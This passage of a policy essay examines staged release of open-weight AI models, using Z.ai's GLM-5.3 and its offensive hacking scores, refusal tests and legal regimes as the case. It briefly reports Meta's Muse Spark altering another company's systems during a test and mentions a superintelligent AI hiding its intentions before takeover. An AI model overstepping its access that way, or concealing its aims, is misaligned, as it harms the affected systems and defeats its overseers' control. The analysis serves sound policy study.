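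Z.ai held the weights back only loosely. On 19 August it opened the model's API to developers in general and said it expected to publish the weights on 28 August, according to 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代*. The wider public was therefore due to have nine days of monitored access before the weights were published. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights, while the full model's were still on hold. Anthropic's researcher used that smaller version to build the $20.40 Chrome exploit.

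Z.ai published the full weights about two weeks after the announcement. It kept a little legal control. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, the licence requires some large companies that host the model for others to pass a security review by Z.ai. That requirement could influence a well-known cloud company, but not a criminal. Even ordinary licence terms are hard to enforce. For example, Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The GLM-5.3 model card has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which need less computer memory.

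The model card lists test scores and explains how to run the model, but it does not describe what the two weeks of safety work involved or found.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He took this as a sign that China's management of open-weight risks was becoming more sophisticated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page on 17 August and warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic later concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though Fasano and colleagues accepted that defenders could benefit too.

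### Whether two weeks could be enough

Z.ai published high scores for finding and exploiting flaws on the day of the announcement, so it already knew that the model was dangerous. It still needed to find out how attackers could use the weights and whether defenders were ready for that. Two weeks is long enough to run a lot of automated tests, but these questions take longer to answer. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, almost three weeks after the date set for publishing the weights, and Anthropic's came out 12 days later, so both were too late to affect the decision.

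Z.ai also announced a date for publishing the weights before it had finished its assessments. It could have postponed publication if the results had been bad, but it doesn't seem to have said which results would make it do so, and so the delay gives the public little assurance.

Z.ai could achieve little of its second aim, which was to strengthen the safeguards. Two more weeks of engineering could well have improved the screening and monitoring on Z.ai's own service, but the model's refusals are the only safeguard included in the downloaded file, and GLM-5.3's were weak. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Another month of refusal training would probably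 have helped only against casual misuse.

More time would have helped defenders substantially. In the simple model of patching, a company that fixes half of its reported flaws every 90 days still has 90% of them open after two weeks, and volunteer projects, at the pace estimated earlier, still have 96% open.

By the time of the announcement, Z.ai had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was still notifying projects about others. Maintainers may have patched some of the rest without announcing it. But coordinated disclosure usually gives them 90 days to patch a flaw, and within two weeks anyone could download a model that might find the same flaws.

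A two-week delay is better than none, and it gave the selected partners time to start searching their own code. A much longer delay makes little sense if a rival is about to publish something similar, but in August Z.ai had a large lead over other open-weight models in this field. It reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, against 32.2% for Kimi K3, the strongest of the three open-weight rivals it listed. Z.ai could probably have withheld the weights for another month or two without a rival releasing a similar model first.

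### The industry letter and the replies

On 24 July, three weeks before Z.ai's announcement, Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a small business or a university build on an advanced model without paying for the best one every time or depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

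A signatory could oppose a ban and still release models in stages. The demand for demonstrated harm is harder to reconcile with staged release, because the early stages are meant to find dangers before they hurt anyone.

In his reply of 27 July, Dario Amodei supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. He also wants mandatory testing, so the effect of his position depends on how many models would fail. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls Anthropic's position ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the tests worked as Amodei wants, they might soon rule out the most useful open models.

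Less than a month after OpenAI signed the letter, its president warned about GLM-5.3. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI supports open weights only for models well behind the frontier. Its own releases fit that policy. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI approved the open-weight gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, and released GPT-5 two days later. Opening only weaker models limits the added risk and also protects OpenAI's most profitable products from free competition.

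Alexander is neutral. He thinks open weights probably can't last, because nobody can permanently prevent people from retraining them for crime, but he doesn't think safety advocates should spend their influence on banning them now. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Governments dislike preparing for threats but react strongly once something bad has happened.
2. Advocates should therefore push for early action only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. A takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, since the system would hide its intentions until it was ready.
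3. Criminal hacking is not. It would cause visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars, and governments would act long before the internet collapsed.
4. Biological attacks are more worrying, but AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably come first.

He admits that step 4 could fail. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that there might be no attempt while AI is only a modest help. He thinks taking this risk gives society a real chance of a future in which people own their AI instead of renting it from a few companies.

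The weak point in this argument is that, after the warning, a government could stop the next model from coming out, but the model that caused the disaster would still be on thousands of computers. Waiting for a small disaster is therefore reasonable only if the models published by then can't cause a large one. That is easier to believe about hacking, where defenders can patch the flaws, than about biology.

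Critics of precaution worry more about rules than about voluntary delay. AI Frontiers argues that closed developers can comply with licensing, export controls and open-ended liability much more easily than open ones, because they control who uses their models. Applying the same rule to both may push developers to keep their best models closed. The commentary suggests that governments build their own ability to spot new risks. It also suggests that many others besides the developer can block harm, such as banks that stop suspicious payments and suppliers who control dangerous materials. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that policy shouldn't favour one kind of model. It cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of open weights helping defenders, but wrongly attributes the breach to Claude instead of OpenAI's agents.

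Most of these objections apply to a law requiring staged release, but not to a developer that delays publication voluntarily. Small developers may be unable to afford secure hosting, vetting and months of monitoring, so requiring all three for every model could protect the largest companies from competition. The case for compulsory stages is therefore much stronger for models with proven dangerous abilities than for open-weight models in general.

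### How the law treats open weights

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open models from some duties. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. These duties don't apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

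The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling users about the risks, because developers can hardly monitor a model after publishing it. The Act doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps.

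The threshold is a poor guide to hacking ability. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active weight per token. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. GLM-5.2 has the same base model, so both models are on the same side of the threshold unless the later training was enormous. Yet one scored more than twice as high as the other on ExploitBench. The Commission's power to designate individual models matters more here, but the Commission has to act before the weights are released.

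In August 2026, the US government had a voluntary safety review that apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little else about the programme was public. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, who feared that officials would restrict Chinese open models.

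MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks they should still be reviewed. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark, whose closed version 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the tests that version 1.1 had to face. Mistakes with closed models can be reversed, so a review that covers only those models would leave out the ones whose mistakes are hardest to correct. It could also give developers a reason to publish weights to avoid scrutiny.

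Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed. If the model is safe even after a hostile expert has altered it, publishing it is much less risky. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because people can strip out its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, which is that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to omit them.

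MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail review. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since copies spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and US law applies to many of those companies. Enforcing a ban through these companies would deter casual users more than capable criminals, so a review is most useful before a model is published. But the US can't force a company in Beijing to wait for one. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition of selling in the American market and seeking an agreement with China.

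Chinese rules wouldn't have required the delay either, judging by Özcan and colleagues' 2025 survey. China's measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Z.ai seems to have decided for itself how long to wait.

### Three imagined models

Suppose three developers each finish a new model and want to publish its weights. One model is well behind the best open-weight model, one is level with it, and one is well ahead of it in hacking.

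The developer should still test the model that is well behind, including by fine-tuning it for harm, to confirm that it is behind in every dangerous field. If it is, there is little reason to stage the release. If the chance of serious harm in the earlier example is 1%, publishing at once is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 150 = 18.3. Hosting first is worth at most 17.5, even if hosting would expose every harmful model, because users lose some of the benefits while they wait. The developer could better spend the time on documentation and on publishing its training data.

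The model that matches the best open one may be quite dangerous, but attackers already have an equivalent. If that cuts the loss from publishing it from 150 to 15, publishing immediately is worth 16.5. Hosting it first, with the early loss cut by the same proportion, is worth at most 15.9. A short delay for outside tests makes sense, but months of staged access would achieve little.

However, it is easy to misjudge whether a model is level with the best open one. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' general index, but GLM-5.3 was far ahead on ExploitBench. Anyone who looked only at the general index would have put GLM-5.3 in the wrong group. Ease of use also matters. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A model that equals the best open one but runs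 on a much cheaper computer makes the same abilities available to more people.

The model that is well ahead in hacking needs the whole sequence. Its developer should give it to defenders first and measure how quickly they patch. At the rates used earlier, a company takes 180 days to cut known flaws to a quarter of the original number, and volunteer projects take about 450. The developer can speed this up by paying for reviewers and patches.

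Meanwhile, researchers can find out how dangerous the model becomes when someone fine-tunes it for attacks, and the public can use it with safeguards. If the original figures are roughly right, publishing the weights is better than continuing to host the model only if these steps have at least about a 90% chance of exposing a harmful model. Few developers could claim a chance that high today. The developer could also publish a version without the special training in hacking and keep the full one on its servers. Others might add that training themselves, but they would need suitable practice tasks, skill and a lot of computing power.

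The developer can reconsider publishing the weights once another open-weight model is as capable as its own, because publishing then adds less risk. If the developer's model matches the best closed ones, UK AISI's measurements suggest a wait of 4 to 7 months. This approach depends on another developer being less careful, but that is likely when there are enough developers, since any one of them can publish alone (the unilateralist's curse).
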